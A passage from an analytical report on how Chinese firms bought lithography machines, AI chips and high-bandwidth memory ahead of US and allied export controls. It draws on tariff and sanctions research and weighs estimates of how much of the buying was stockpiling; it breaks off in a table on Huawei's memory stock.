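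The 50 extra machines can go on printing chips for as long as the factory can maintain them, whereas a stockpile of chips gets used up. They let the factory keep to its expansion plan for 16.5 months, after which its capacity stops growing but does not shrink as long as the machines are maintained. An extra month of window is therefore worse for the controlling governments when the product is a machine. In the example, that month gives the buyer 4.5 more machines that can run for years, while a month of buying memory at two and a half times the normal rate gives it six extra weeks of supply.

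AI chips fall in between. A server maker uses them up, but a data centre's owner runs them for years, so for the owner they are more like machines.

Obsolescence limits how far ahead it makes sense to buy. An AI chip loses value quickly as faster ones come out, so one that sits in a warehouse for two years loses much of its useful life. Lithography machines stay useful for longer. SMIC, for example, has made 7-nanometre chips with older immersion machines.

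Under export controls, the value of a stockpiled chip or machine depends on the best alternative the buyer can still get. If the controls also cover next year's chips, this year's chips keep more of their value in China than elsewhere. A good domestic machine would reduce the value of every imported one in storage, so a chipmaker that expects China to build its own scanners soon has less reason to stockpile ASML's.

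### State money, and goods that are not yet restricted

State finance changes both sides of the inequality. Cheap loans lower C, and L rises if the government also counts losses that the factory would not bear, such as those of car and phone makers that need its chips. With an interest-free loan, C in the first example falls from $9 million to $6 million, and the minimum probability at which buying early pays falls from 10 to about 7 percent. If the state also values the machine at twice the factory's own profit, that probability falls to about 3 percent. Money cannot raise the ceiling if the supplier is already delivering all it can, but it makes the buyer more likely to reach the ceiling.

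The same rule explains why firms buy goods that no government has restricted. A spare part may cost only $100,000, and keeping it in reserve for a year may cost perhaps $15,000. If a missing part would stop a machine and cost the factory $10 million, holding the spare is worthwhile even if the chance of a control that year is one in 600. Buyers can also make a good guess at which goods will be restricted next. After the first Dutch export control, the models just outside its overlay limit were the obvious candidates for the second.

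Thubron's *Chinese companies are filling warehouses with chipmaking equipment* relays two anonymous accounts from early 2023 that are consistent with this. A source in the industry's supply chain said that one Beijing firm had filled several large warehouses with materials and components, including some not on the American control list. A purchasing agent in Tokyo said that Chinese customers were overbuying Japanese components and equipment, although Japan had not yet started to write its rule. Neither source gave quantities, so the accounts are evidence that some firms bought ahead but not of how much they bought.

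### What importers do before a tariff

Economists have measured anticipatory buying mostly for tariffs. The closest parallel to a possible export control is the US Congress's annual vote in the 1990s on whether to keep tariffs on Chinese goods at their normal, low rates. Congress never ended the low rates, but if it had, the average tariff would have been about ten times higher.

Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, use monthly trade data from 1991 to 2007 for 1,812 groups of products. To remove ordinary seasonal patterns, such as toy imports before Christmas, they compare American imports from China with American imports from other countries, with Chinese exports to Europe, and with the years after the votes ended. Imports of a product facing the median threat, a tariff increase of 31 percentage points, were about 8 percent higher than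 normal around the time of the vote and about 8 percent lower the following winter, even though the tariff never changed.

An estimate based on the size of this swing puts the chance importers saw of losing the low tariffs at only 3.2 percent a year. The expected cost of waiting was about 1 percent of the price, but importers still changed their orders. The swing was more than twice as large for goods that are easy to store.

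In their model, a tariff increase that was certain to happen, but had the same expected value, would have produced a swing about a quarter larger. Firms buy a little less when the bad event may never happen, since they cannot return what they have bought. Multiplying p by L, as the inequality does, therefore slightly overstates how much they will buy, but it is a reasonable approximation.

How early firms start depends on what they know. In simulations by Alessandria and colleagues, imports rise only in the last two or three months, because an importer that knows the date of the vote can save on storage by waiting. Firms start earlier when they have an official warning but no firm date. Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026), in *Tariff Front-Running*, match shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 American importers for 2012 to 2019, a period that includes President Trump's tariffs on steel, aluminium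 and Chinese goods. The firms' imports and inventories began to rise four quarters before a tariff, around when the government opened the investigation that led to it. They also began buying the same products from countries the tariff would not affect. This supports counting a buyer's window from the first credible sign of a control rather than from the rule's publication.

Firms do not always stock up when they have advance notice, however. In *Did Importers Try to Front-Run Recent Tariffs on China?*, a Kansas City Fed analysis, Cook and Dzholos (2025) studied tariffs that Washington announced in May 2024 and applied to steel and aluminium that September. They found that imports of Chinese electric-car batteries, which are hard to replace, rose by 15 percent after the announcement, while imports of Chinese steel and aluminium fell relative to imports from other countries. In the inequality,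 L was too small to justify stockpiling for buyers who could get their steel elsewhere.

Buyers shift their purchases much more when they are certain a change is coming. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) cut tariffs every January on a published schedule, so importers had a reason to wait for the next cut. *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?* (Khan and Khederlarian, 2018) finds that for each percentage point of the coming cut, American imports from Mexico fell by 6 percent in November and December, then rose by 12 percent after the cut. With the congressional votes, where the risk was small, imports rose by only about a quarter of a percent for each percentage point of the threatened tariff.

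A large tariff with a known date can shift a whole country's imports. The economist Junyuan Chen notes that American imports reached a record $419 billion in March 2025, just before President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, and fell to $337 billion in June. The Federal Reserve (2025) attributes the rise in early 2025 to firms shipping goods ahead of the expected tariffs, especially from the euro area and Taiwan.

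These percentages are a poor guide to how many lithography machines a Chinese chipmaker will buy. The tariff studies cover ordinary goods with many suppliers, who could easily ship 8 percent more for a few months. ASML has a limited number of machines to sell, and the Dutch government can refuse it an export licence during the lag. But the conditions that made importers buy more in these studies mostly apply to Chinese chipmakers too. Their machines are hard to replace and keep their value in storage, and from October 2022 the risk of losing access was surely far above 3 percent.

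### When a threat of sanctions reduces trade

Sanctions are closer to export controls than tariffs are, but the evidence on them conflicts. *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) compares threatened and imposed sanctions from 1960 to 2009. It uses a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries would normally trade from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Imposed sanctions reduced trade, but threats increased it, even in food and medicine. Afesorgbor suggests that firms on both sides were stockpiling, though trade totals alone cannot confirm this because they don't record what buyers store.

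*Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) also uses a gravity model but finds the opposite, that trade is already falling before governments officially impose sanctions. This may be because it looks at the run-up to sanctions that were imposed, when relations between the two countries may already have been breaking down. Threats also include bluffs, which may leave trade relations intact. There is less disagreement about the direction of the effect once sanctions are imposed. *From Imposition to Lifting*, a Drexel University working paper, estimates that imposed sanctions reduce trade between the two sides by 58 percent.

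The most detailed evidence against stockpiling comes from Russia. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records up to the end of 2023 and the product lists of nine sanctioning governments. Most of the sanctions came within two months of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, too suddenly for anyone to prepare. The later ones were easier to foresee, because nearly all covered products that another government had already restricted. Russian importers facing these later sanctions were in much the same position as Chinese chipmakers waiting for the Netherlands and Japan to follow the United States.

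Russian importers did not stock up from the countries that were about to impose sanctions. Egorov and colleagues compared these imports with the same products from other countries and with other products from the same country. They found that imports that would later come under sanctions had fallen 34 percent from their pre-war level before the sanctions took effect, and 47 percent afterwards. Russian importers did stockpile some goods through friendly countries such as China, Turkey and Kazakhstan. Those countries' shipments of products that would later face sanctions rose by about 30 percent (0.26 log points) before any government had restricted them. Most of these goods came originally from the sanctioning countries. Lithography machines are much harder to reroute this way than chips.

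Egorov and colleagues do not know exactly why direct trade fell, but they think exporters were winding down business they expected to lose. If so, the maximum delivery rate dropped below the normal one, and Russian buyers could not stock up directly. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had too much revenue at stake in China to wind down early, and they faced no war or consumer boycott that would drive them out. Unlike Russian importers, Chinese chipmakers therefore had suppliers who wanted to keep selling until the last permitted day.

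## How many lithography machines China bought, and how much of it was stockpiling

China bought about 90 immersion lithography machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. In *Protecting the Foundation*, a statement to a US House subcommittee, former White House and State Department official McGuire (2025) cites this increase as evidence of stockpiling. Other published counts roughly agree with his numbers, but ASML attributes the increase to new factories and old orders. About half of the machines China received from 2023 to 2025 seem to have arrived after the Dutch government began to require a licence for them, so slow rule-making cannot explain those sales.

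### Customs records and ASML's sales

Chinese customs recorded $2.58 billion of lithography imports from the Netherlands in the first seven months of 2023, and monthly imports surged from July to November. The Dutch government had published its first rule on 30 June, and ASML could ship the newer immersion models only until the end of the year. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, economist Sander Tordoir attributes the surge to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

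The timing supports Tordoir's claim, but customs totals lack most of the information needed to prove it. They combine immersion machines with dry ones (DUV machines without the layer of water), and they don't identify the buyer. At about $70 million each, $2.58 billion would pay for at most about 37 immersion machines.

ASML's accounts show how much of its sales went to China. The quarterly shares in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* and The Edge Singapore. The other figures come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026), a Hungarian news report, and from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

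| Period | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2023 | 24% | Machine sales |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% | Machine sales |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 47% | Machine sales |
| All of 2024 | 36% | All sales, including servicing |
| All of 2024 | 41% | Probably machine sales |
| First quarter of 2025 | 24% | All sales, including servicing |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 27% | Machine sales |
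| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% | Machine sales |
| All of 2025 | 33% | Probably machine sales |

Chinese customers bought $2.6 billion of equipment from ASML in the third quarter of 2023, including measuring machines. That is about as much as customs had recorded for lithography in the previous seven months. The jump may have been a rush to beat the Dutch deadline, but a similar one occurred in the third quarter of 2025, when no new Dutch limit on immersion machines took effect. China's share of ASML's quarterly sales can change a lot because each machine costs tens of millions of euros, and it also rises when customers elsewhere buy less.

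These are shares of revenue. WinFuture describes the 41 and 33 percent as shares of machines delivered, but that cannot be right for 2024, when China took 59 percent of ASML's lithography machines. China's share of revenue was lower because it could not buy EUV machines, which cost far more than the others.

### Counting the machines

The most reliable data on units come from ASML itself, which gave its sales to China to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee divided them by the worldwide totals in ASML's annual report:

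| China's share of ASML's machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The committee published only percentages. The American Enterprise Institute estimates the number of machines for 2024 from ASML's worldwide shipments of 374 DUV machines, 129 of which were immersion machines. It takes 70 percent of the 129 to get about 90 machines, which it values at $5 billion to $7 billion. McGuire also gives 90 machines and 70 percent, and cites the committee, so the two are the same estimate. It is a good estimate because both the 129 and the 70 percent come from ASML.

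The fullest estimate of China's immersion lithography machines comes from a September 2026 analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which Shilov (2026) reported the following month in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. According to WinFuture, the Centre counts about 343 machines delivered to China since 2012, including 270 NXT:1980i, 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i machines. The other 45 are presumably older models. The Centre estimates that Chinese companies bought 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total. WinFuture cautions that ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to verify this, and that some of the machines may no longer be in use.

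The estimate passes some rough checks. It implies a price of about €65 million per machine, within the range of the American Enterprise Institute's valuation. At that price, the 90 machines would make up a little over half of ASML's sales to China in 2024, which leaves a plausible amount for dry machines, measuring equipment and servicing. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines worldwide in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, so 89 going to China would be 68 percent of the total, close to its share the year before. The 2025 figure is less certain than the 2024 one because the committee's unit data end in 2024.

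A second estimate, by @lithos_graphein, puts the fleet at about 350 machines in operation in November 2026, worth over $25 billion. It may not be independent of the first. If China already had 343 machines at the start of the year, it can have received only a few more in 2026, unless older ones went out of use.

The earlier years can be filled in with AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which says China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. That must mean immersion machines only, because the committee's percentages imply about 157 dry ones in 2024 alone. Subtracting the known years gives a rough history:

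| Period | Immersion machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2020 | About 74 | What remains of the 343 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 30 to 40 | McGuire: 15 to 20 a year |
| 2023 | 50 to 60 | What remains of the 180 |
| 2024 | About 90 | American Enterprise Institute; Centre for Technology & Statecraft |
| 2025 | About 89 | Centre for Technology & Statecraft |

More than half of the fleet therefore arrived in 2024 and 2025.

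The committee also found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. If China bought 90 of the NXT:1980i in 2024, it bought a little over 30 in 2023. The other 20 to 30 machines it bought that year would then be newer models, which matches the 28 in the Centre's count. So the 2023 Dutch rule kept the number of newer machines small, but part of the demand moved to the NXT:1980i, which the rule left out. Purchases of that model rose by nearly 60, while total immersion purchases rose by only 30 to 40.

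### How many would China have bought anyway?

Stockpiling is whatever a firm buys beyond what it would have bought if it had expected no export controls. Nobody can observe that baseline, so any estimate of stockpiling depends on the baseline chosen. China bought about 230 to 240 immersion machines from 2023 to 2025, and the table compares this total with four possible baselines.

| Assumption about normal purchases | Normal purchases, 2023 to 2025 | Machines above normal |
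|---|---|---|
| They stay at the rate of 2021 and 2022 | 45 to 60 | 170 to 195 |
| ASML had delivered only half of what China ordered in 2021 and 2022, and catches up | 120 to 160 | 70 to 120 |
| The fleet grows in line with China's output of older chips | 105 to 115 | 115 to 135 |
| China's share of immersion machines grows in proportion to its share of dry ones | 160 to 170 | About 70 |

The first baseline, implied by McGuire's comparison of 90 machines with 15 to 20, is too low because chipmakers everywhere were short of equipment in 2021 and 2022 and ASML could not fill its orders. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, acknowledged in October 2023 that the company had not shipped enough machines to Chinese customers, Tom's Hardware reports. Some toolmakers similarly told the House Select Committee on the CCP that they shipped Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022 when customers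 outside China cut their investment in 2023.

The second baseline allows for that backlog by assuming, for illustration, that ASML had delivered half of what Chinese customers ordered. Normal demand would then have been 30 to 40 machines a year, and ASML would still have owed another 30 to 40 from 2021 and 2022. Together, these would explain more than half of the purchases. But some of the old orders may have been precautionary too. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and a US advisory commission publicly recommended controls on immersion machines in 2021. If a chipmaker ordered extra machines in response, their later delivery would appear in ASML's accounts as ordinary backlog.

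Weak demand elsewhere better explains how China could get so many machines than why it wanted them. ASML produced 129 immersion machines in 2024. If TSMC, Samsung and others had wanted their usual number, ASML could have sent 90 to China only by making those customers wait. The downturn made those machines available just when Chinese firms had the strongest reason to buy them.

#### New factories

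Growth in China's chip industry is the strongest alternative to stockpiling as an explanation for its purchases of lithography machines. McGuire says almost 60 percent of the factories for older chips that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 are in China. China made 34 percent of the world's older chips in 2023, and a projection he cites has that share rising to 47 percent by 2027.

The third baseline tests whether that growth is large enough. If world output of older chips grew by 10 percent a year over those four years, a generous assumption, China's output would double. China had about 104 to 114 immersion machines at the end of 2022, so doubling its fleet would take about 105 to 115 more, and it bought twice that number. The calculation assumes that each additional chip needs as much immersion lithography as before, which may be wrong. Factories use immersion machines for the finest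 layers of 28-nanometre chips but don't need them for 90-nanometre chips, so a shift towards 28 nanometres would increase demand for the machines faster than chip output. Memory makers also buy immersion machines.

#### The comparison with dry machines

The fourth baseline is the most useful, because it uses China's actual purchases of dry machines, a similar product that the Dutch rules did not cover. If China bought more of everything because it was building factories or because other customers had stepped back, its share of dry machines should have risen too. It did, from 36 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2024. Had China's share of immersion machines grown in the same proportion, it would have reached 46 percent in 2024 instead of 70, or about 60 machines instead of 90. The same calculation leaves 8 to 10 machines unexplained in 2023. No share for dry machines has been published for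 2025, so the baseline assumes 60 immersion machines again.

On this measure, something specific to immersion machines, most likely fear of controls, accounts for only about 70 of the 230 to 240. The estimate is probably low, because fear of controls could also have increased purchases of dry machines. A chipmaker that rushes to build a factory while it can still get immersion machines also needs dry ones for the less detailed layers, and Chinese buyers may have feared that dry machines would be controlled next.

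Without the first baseline, the estimates of stockpiling range from 70 to 135 machines, or 30 to somewhat over 50 percent of what China bought in those three years. That is a large share, but it doesn't justify counting the whole increase in purchases, let alone the whole fleet, as a stockpile.

#### Machines in use can still be a stockpile

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, rejected the idea of stockpiling in October 2025. According to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*, he told reporters that the "systems that we ship are actually in a chips factory". ASML is in a good position to know, since its engineers install and service the machines. His statement is evidence against the stronger versions of the stockpiling claim, in which scanners sit in crates.

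Putting machines to work at once does not rule out stockpiling as defined here. A company that expects to lose access in 2026 may build a factory in 2024 instead of 2028 and use the machines immediately, but it has still bought them early because of the control. To tell whether this happened, one would need to know how busy the machines are and whether their owners would have built the factories so soon without the threat of a ban. ASML also has an interest in the answer, because if its customers had stocked up, investors would expect sales to fall and governments would have another reason to tighten the rules.

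### Machines bought with a licence

The Dutch government has required a licence for the NXT:1980i since 7 September 2024. China bought an estimated 89 of the machines in 2025, and if ASML spread its 2024 deliveries evenly over the year, about 28 of that year's 90 also arrived after the requirement began. Together, these roughly 117 machines make up 43 percent of all the NXT:1980i machines in China.

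The lag can't have caused these sales, because the Dutch control was already in force. The Dutch government either granted new licences or left earlier ones valid. The buyers may well have been stockpiling, since they had reason to expect licences to become harder to get. But an earlier Dutch rule with the same licensing policy would also have let them stockpile.

If the 70 to 135 extra machines arrived at the same pace as the rest, about half of them, or roughly 35 to 65, came before the Dutch licence requirement for the NXT:1980i. This is a better estimate of how many extra machines the delay allowed than the 179 machines of 2024 and 2025, and much better than the 343 in the full fleet. It is still rough, because the pace of deliveries within 2024 is unknown. Chinese customers took an unusually large share of ASML's sales in the third quarter and may have hurried to get machines in before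 September.

It also matters who bought the machines, because the American rule on this model applied only to certain advanced factories. McGuire thinks the machines are "almost certainly going primarily to China's national champions", meaning favoured companies such as SMIC. But the AI Futures Project says the controls have cut SMIC and similar firms off from new ASML immersion machines. Both could be partly right, because a large chipmaker has many subsidiaries and the United States has restricted only some of them.

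According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, ASML's sales to Chinese firms that were on a US restriction list at the time came to $2.98 billion in 2024. That is about a quarter of its total sales to China that year, which McGuire puts at over $11.5 billion. The rest went to firms that the United States had not listed, some of which it listed later. For instance, SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers the committee links to Huawei, were among ASML's top 30 customers in China from 2022 to 2024, but were added to the Entity List only in December 2024.

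The committee says that Chinese manufacturers bought the NXT:1980i "purportedly" for factories making older chips. ASML also describes its business in China as serving makers of older and mid-range chips. The same machine can print 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning, so a buyer could later use it for more advanced chips than it stated at the time of sale. The stated purpose does explain why so many of the sales were legal, which reflects a gap in what the controls covered more than a lag between US and allied controls.

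### The fall and recovery of 2026

A buyer that has stocked up should buy less afterwards, as American importers did after each congressional vote on Chinese tariffs. Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip 'signficantly' in 2026* (2025) reports a forecast that seemed to fit this pattern. In October 2025, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected the company's Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026. ASML (2025) did not expect its total sales to fall, so the decline would be specific to China. Dassen said this decline had nothing to do with stockpiling.

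Sales to China fell at first. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML (2026) reported total sales of €8.8 billion in the first quarter and €9.3 billion in the second, so China's share was about €2.9 billion. At that rate, full-year sales to China would be little more than half the 2024 level. China's own immersion machines are too few to explain the fall, since HotHardware puts planned output at about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

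ASML's total sales then rose by a quarter to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026). ASML now expects China to make up about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In July, ASML had forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for the year. These forecasts imply that ASML's sales to China will total €8.6 billion to €9 billion in 2026, with about €6 billion of that in the second half, twice as much as in the first. These amounts are approximate because news reports do not always separate ASML's machine sales from its total sales.

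Fouquet attributes the strong Chinese demand to domestic investment in chip production. He expects continued factory construction to support demand in 2027 and beyond, Zhang reports. The quick recovery fits his explanation, since companies with a large unused stock of machines would have had little reason to start buying again after six months.

It also fits a second rush to buy. A bill in the US Congress would ban all sales of immersion machines to China, so every Chinese chipmaker has a reason to take delivery while it can. Weak demand elsewhere is a less convincing explanation for 2026 than for 2023, because ASML now says it cannot keep up with orders for AI chipmaking. However, that shortage may concern EUV machines more than immersion ones.

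The timing of the sales doesn't show which explanation is more likely, because customers order these machines long before ASML delivers them. Some of the machines arriving in the second half of 2026 may have been ordered before the bill was a serious prospect. Monthly figures for new Chinese orders of each model would be more informative. If orders for immersion machines rose as the bill advanced and orders for dry machines did not, stockpiling would be the more likely cause. If both rose together, Fouquet's new factories would explain more of the increase.

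## Stockpiles of AI chips and memory

The United States can stop most sales of AI chips and memory without waiting for an ally, because Nvidia is an American company and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers TSMC and Samsung. The lag between US and allied controls was therefore zero in all four cases below, but Chinese buyers had between ten weeks and ten months to buy ahead, because they heard about each control before it was issued and some of the rules then gave sellers extra time to ship.

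### Huawei and TSMC in 2020

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making chips that Huawei designed. Reuters reported in February 2020 that American officials were considering stopping this, and BIS did so on 15 May by requiring foreign factories with American equipment to get a licence to make Huawei's chips.

BIS gave those factories 120 days to deliver what they were already making. The Commerce Department said this was to spare them "immediate adverse economic impacts", as quoted by the trade publication Converge Digest. The exemption applied only if a production step had begun by 15 May, a Commerce official said, according to Export Compliance Daily. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the shipping deadline as midnight on 14 September.

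An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so 120 days was about long enough for TSMC to finish the wafers already on its production lines. An order placed on 16 May could not add to Huawei's stock, and TSMC stopped accepting new orders from the company. Huawei could build up extra stock only through orders it placed before the rule, either in the three months after the first press reports or earlier.

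Neither company has published how many chips TSMC delivered in those 120 days. Nikkei Asia, citing anonymous sources, reported in May 2020 that Huawei had stockpiled up to two years' supply of some American chips, but these were Intel's server processors and Xilinx's programmable chips, not the chips TSMC made for Huawei. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei had a 7-nanometre AI chip ready for production at TSMC in 2020, just as the Chinese government was ordering its agencies to replace foreign technology within three years. The new rule left Huawei unable to meet that demand, even with any AI chips it had stockpiled, and Nvidia got the business.

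### Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed just under the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Buyers of these chips could guess that Washington might lower the limits, and in late June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US government was considering it.

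In August the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024.

BIS announced the new limits on 17 October 2023 and planned to apply them 30 days later. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits applied to its data-centre chips immediately. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had already completed its 2023 deliveries to China and had hoped to make some of its 2024 deliveries before the limits took effect. Cutting the grace period from 30 days to six prevented most of those early deliveries. Perhaps a fifth of the reported orders, by value, reached China.

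The size of these orders is reasonably well documented, but the motive is less clear. ChatGPT had set off a worldwide rush for AI chips a few months earlier, so the four companies would have wanted many of them anyway. They also had less room to speed up their purchases than Chinese chipmakers had when buying from ASML during the 2023 downturn. CSIS points out that Nvidia had not been able to make enough chips since 2022, so each chip it sent to China left another customer without one.

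The chips that did arrive remained useful for years. The AI company DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s. In the September 2025 SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues still expected H800s to help train new Chinese models.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, complied with the 2023 limits. CSIS cites a report that Nvidia shipped about a million of them to China in 2024. Bloomberg reported on 29 January 2025 that officials in the new Trump administration were discussing restrictions on the H20. On 9 April, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, which left a window of ten weeks after the Bloomberg report.

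The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Far fewer arrived. Nvidia's accounts show H20 sales of $4.6 billion between 27 January, when its financial quarter began, and 9 April. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

Sales of $4.6 billion in 72 days equal a rate of $5.8 billion a quarter. CSIS puts Nvidia's revenue from all its Chinese customers in the previous year at $17 billion, an average of $4.25 billion a quarter. Nvidia was therefore delivering chips at least a third faster than before. Fear of an export control can explain only part of the increase, because DeepSeek's success that January also made Chinese companies want more computing power. Alibaba, for example, announced very large chip purchases soon afterwards.

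The H20 case also shows the risk of buying ahead. Within months, the administration said it would grant licences for the H20 after all, and it later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 (Grunewald and Akula, 2026, *High-Bandwidth Memory*). A company that had stockpiled H20s for fear of a permanent ban would have been left with outdated chips.

### Ten months' warning on memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the clearest case of stockpiling in response to leaks. The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted AI processors but let Chinese companies buy nearly as much HBM as they liked, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Of the three main suppliers, Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK hynix had sold all of its 2024 output and almost all of its 2025 output, mostly to American AI companies. Samsung had failed to win those customers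 and had HBM left to sell to Chinese buyers.

*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, Reuters, 6 August 2024) reported that Chinese companies had been increasing their purchases from Samsung since early 2024. Its three anonymous sources said the buyers included Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, satellite manufacturers and a chip start-up called Haawking. One source said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

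The report is good evidence that firms were buying ahead, since it appeared four months before the rule and its sources described the motive directly. It is weaker evidence of how much they bought, because the 30 percent figure comes from one person, there is no figure for the previous year to compare it with, and the sources found the number of stacks hard to estimate.

Buyers had plenty of warning before the rule. Grunewald and Akula count nine months of official signals. Reuters reported in the summer that the government planned to publish the rule in August, and CSIS says the plan to restrict HBM for the whole of China leaked to Bloomberg around the same time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December, but sellers of HBM did not have to comply until 31 December.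 During those 29 days, buyers could read in the rule exactly which memory would be restricted.

The rule covered the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies had been buying. It measures how much data a stack can move per second for each square millimetre of its area. According to Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, it requires a licence above 2 gigabytes, which every HBM stack in production exceeded, and BIS reviews applications from Chinese companies with a presumption of denial. Stacks up to 3.3 gigabytes can still go to China on strict conditions, including a ban on using them for AI, according to CSIS. Only HBM2, a type from 2016, qualifies for this exception. Chinese companies mainly wanted its successor, HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best memory on sale but which Huawei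 was using in its Ascend AI chips.

CSIS calls the handling of the leak an "egregious failure". It compares it to a government debating whether to launch a surprise attack and compromising by "attacking without the surprise".

South Korea did not have to write a matching rule, but BIS put the memory control in the same package as new controls on chipmaking equipment, for which it wanted Japanese and Dutch cooperation. If talks with Japan and the Netherlands delayed the package from August to December, they also gave Chinese companies four more months to buy Korean memory.

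The long run-up to the December rules also led CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, to stockpile. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT expected to be put on the Entity List and bought years' worth of machines in 2024. The rules left it off the list. Grunewald and Akula attribute the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45 percent of its revenue in China. They cite an analysis finding that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

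### Where the 7 million stacks come from

SemiAnalysis first estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis broke this total down. They attribute 11.4 million stacks to Samsung's direct sales to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date, and the rest to other suppliers and routes.

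They cite no customs data or company records for these numbers and do not explain how they arrived at them. They also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", so the 7 million may cover October to December rather than December alone.

Samsung more likely shipped the 7 million stacks over the last quarter of 2024 than in December alone. Suppose it delivered all 11.4 million stacks that year. If 7 million left in December, the other months averaged 0.4 million, and shipments rose more than seventeenfold in one month. If the 7 million were spread over the last quarter, shipments rose about fivefold, from about 0.5 million a month to 2.3 million. That is still a large increase, but a supplier with spare capacity and four months' notice could manage it more easily.

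Samsung could not have made that memory after seeing the rule, because the research group Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip. Most of what Samsung shipped in December must therefore have been in its warehouses or on its production lines already. Chinese companies had time to order it because of the leaks, and Samsung was able to deliver it during the grace period.

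Later publications repeat the estimate without confirming it. Grunewald and Akula add the 7 million to 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had bought earlier, also from Samsung, which gives the same total of 13 million but leaves nothing for the other suppliers. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million and says that Huawei collected them in the last few months of 2024, although Reuters' sources described heavy buying since the start of the year. The total is more credible than the split by month. CSIS's industry sources independently said that Huawei had enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year of its planned production, and Huawei went on to make enough chips to require a stock of several million.

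Most of this was stockpiling in the strict sense. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. Most were 910Bs, which use four memory stacks each. If one in five stacks is lost during assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, that year's production needed about 2.5 million stacks. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, which is about four times what it needed for 2024. Huawei was planning to expand and would have bought some memory in advance anyway, but it is unlikely to have bought four years' worth at its 2024 rate of production.

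### How the memory kept Huawei's production going

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) with eight stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei would finish only 805,000 Ascend chips in total because it lacked the HBM for more. China's own memory makers could not yet supply the rest, since CXMT had barely begun to produce HBM.

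The Chinese government seems to have seen the problem the same way. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or TSMC's services.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough account of how Huawei used its stock:

| | Stacks of HBM |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the 13 million | 10.4 million |
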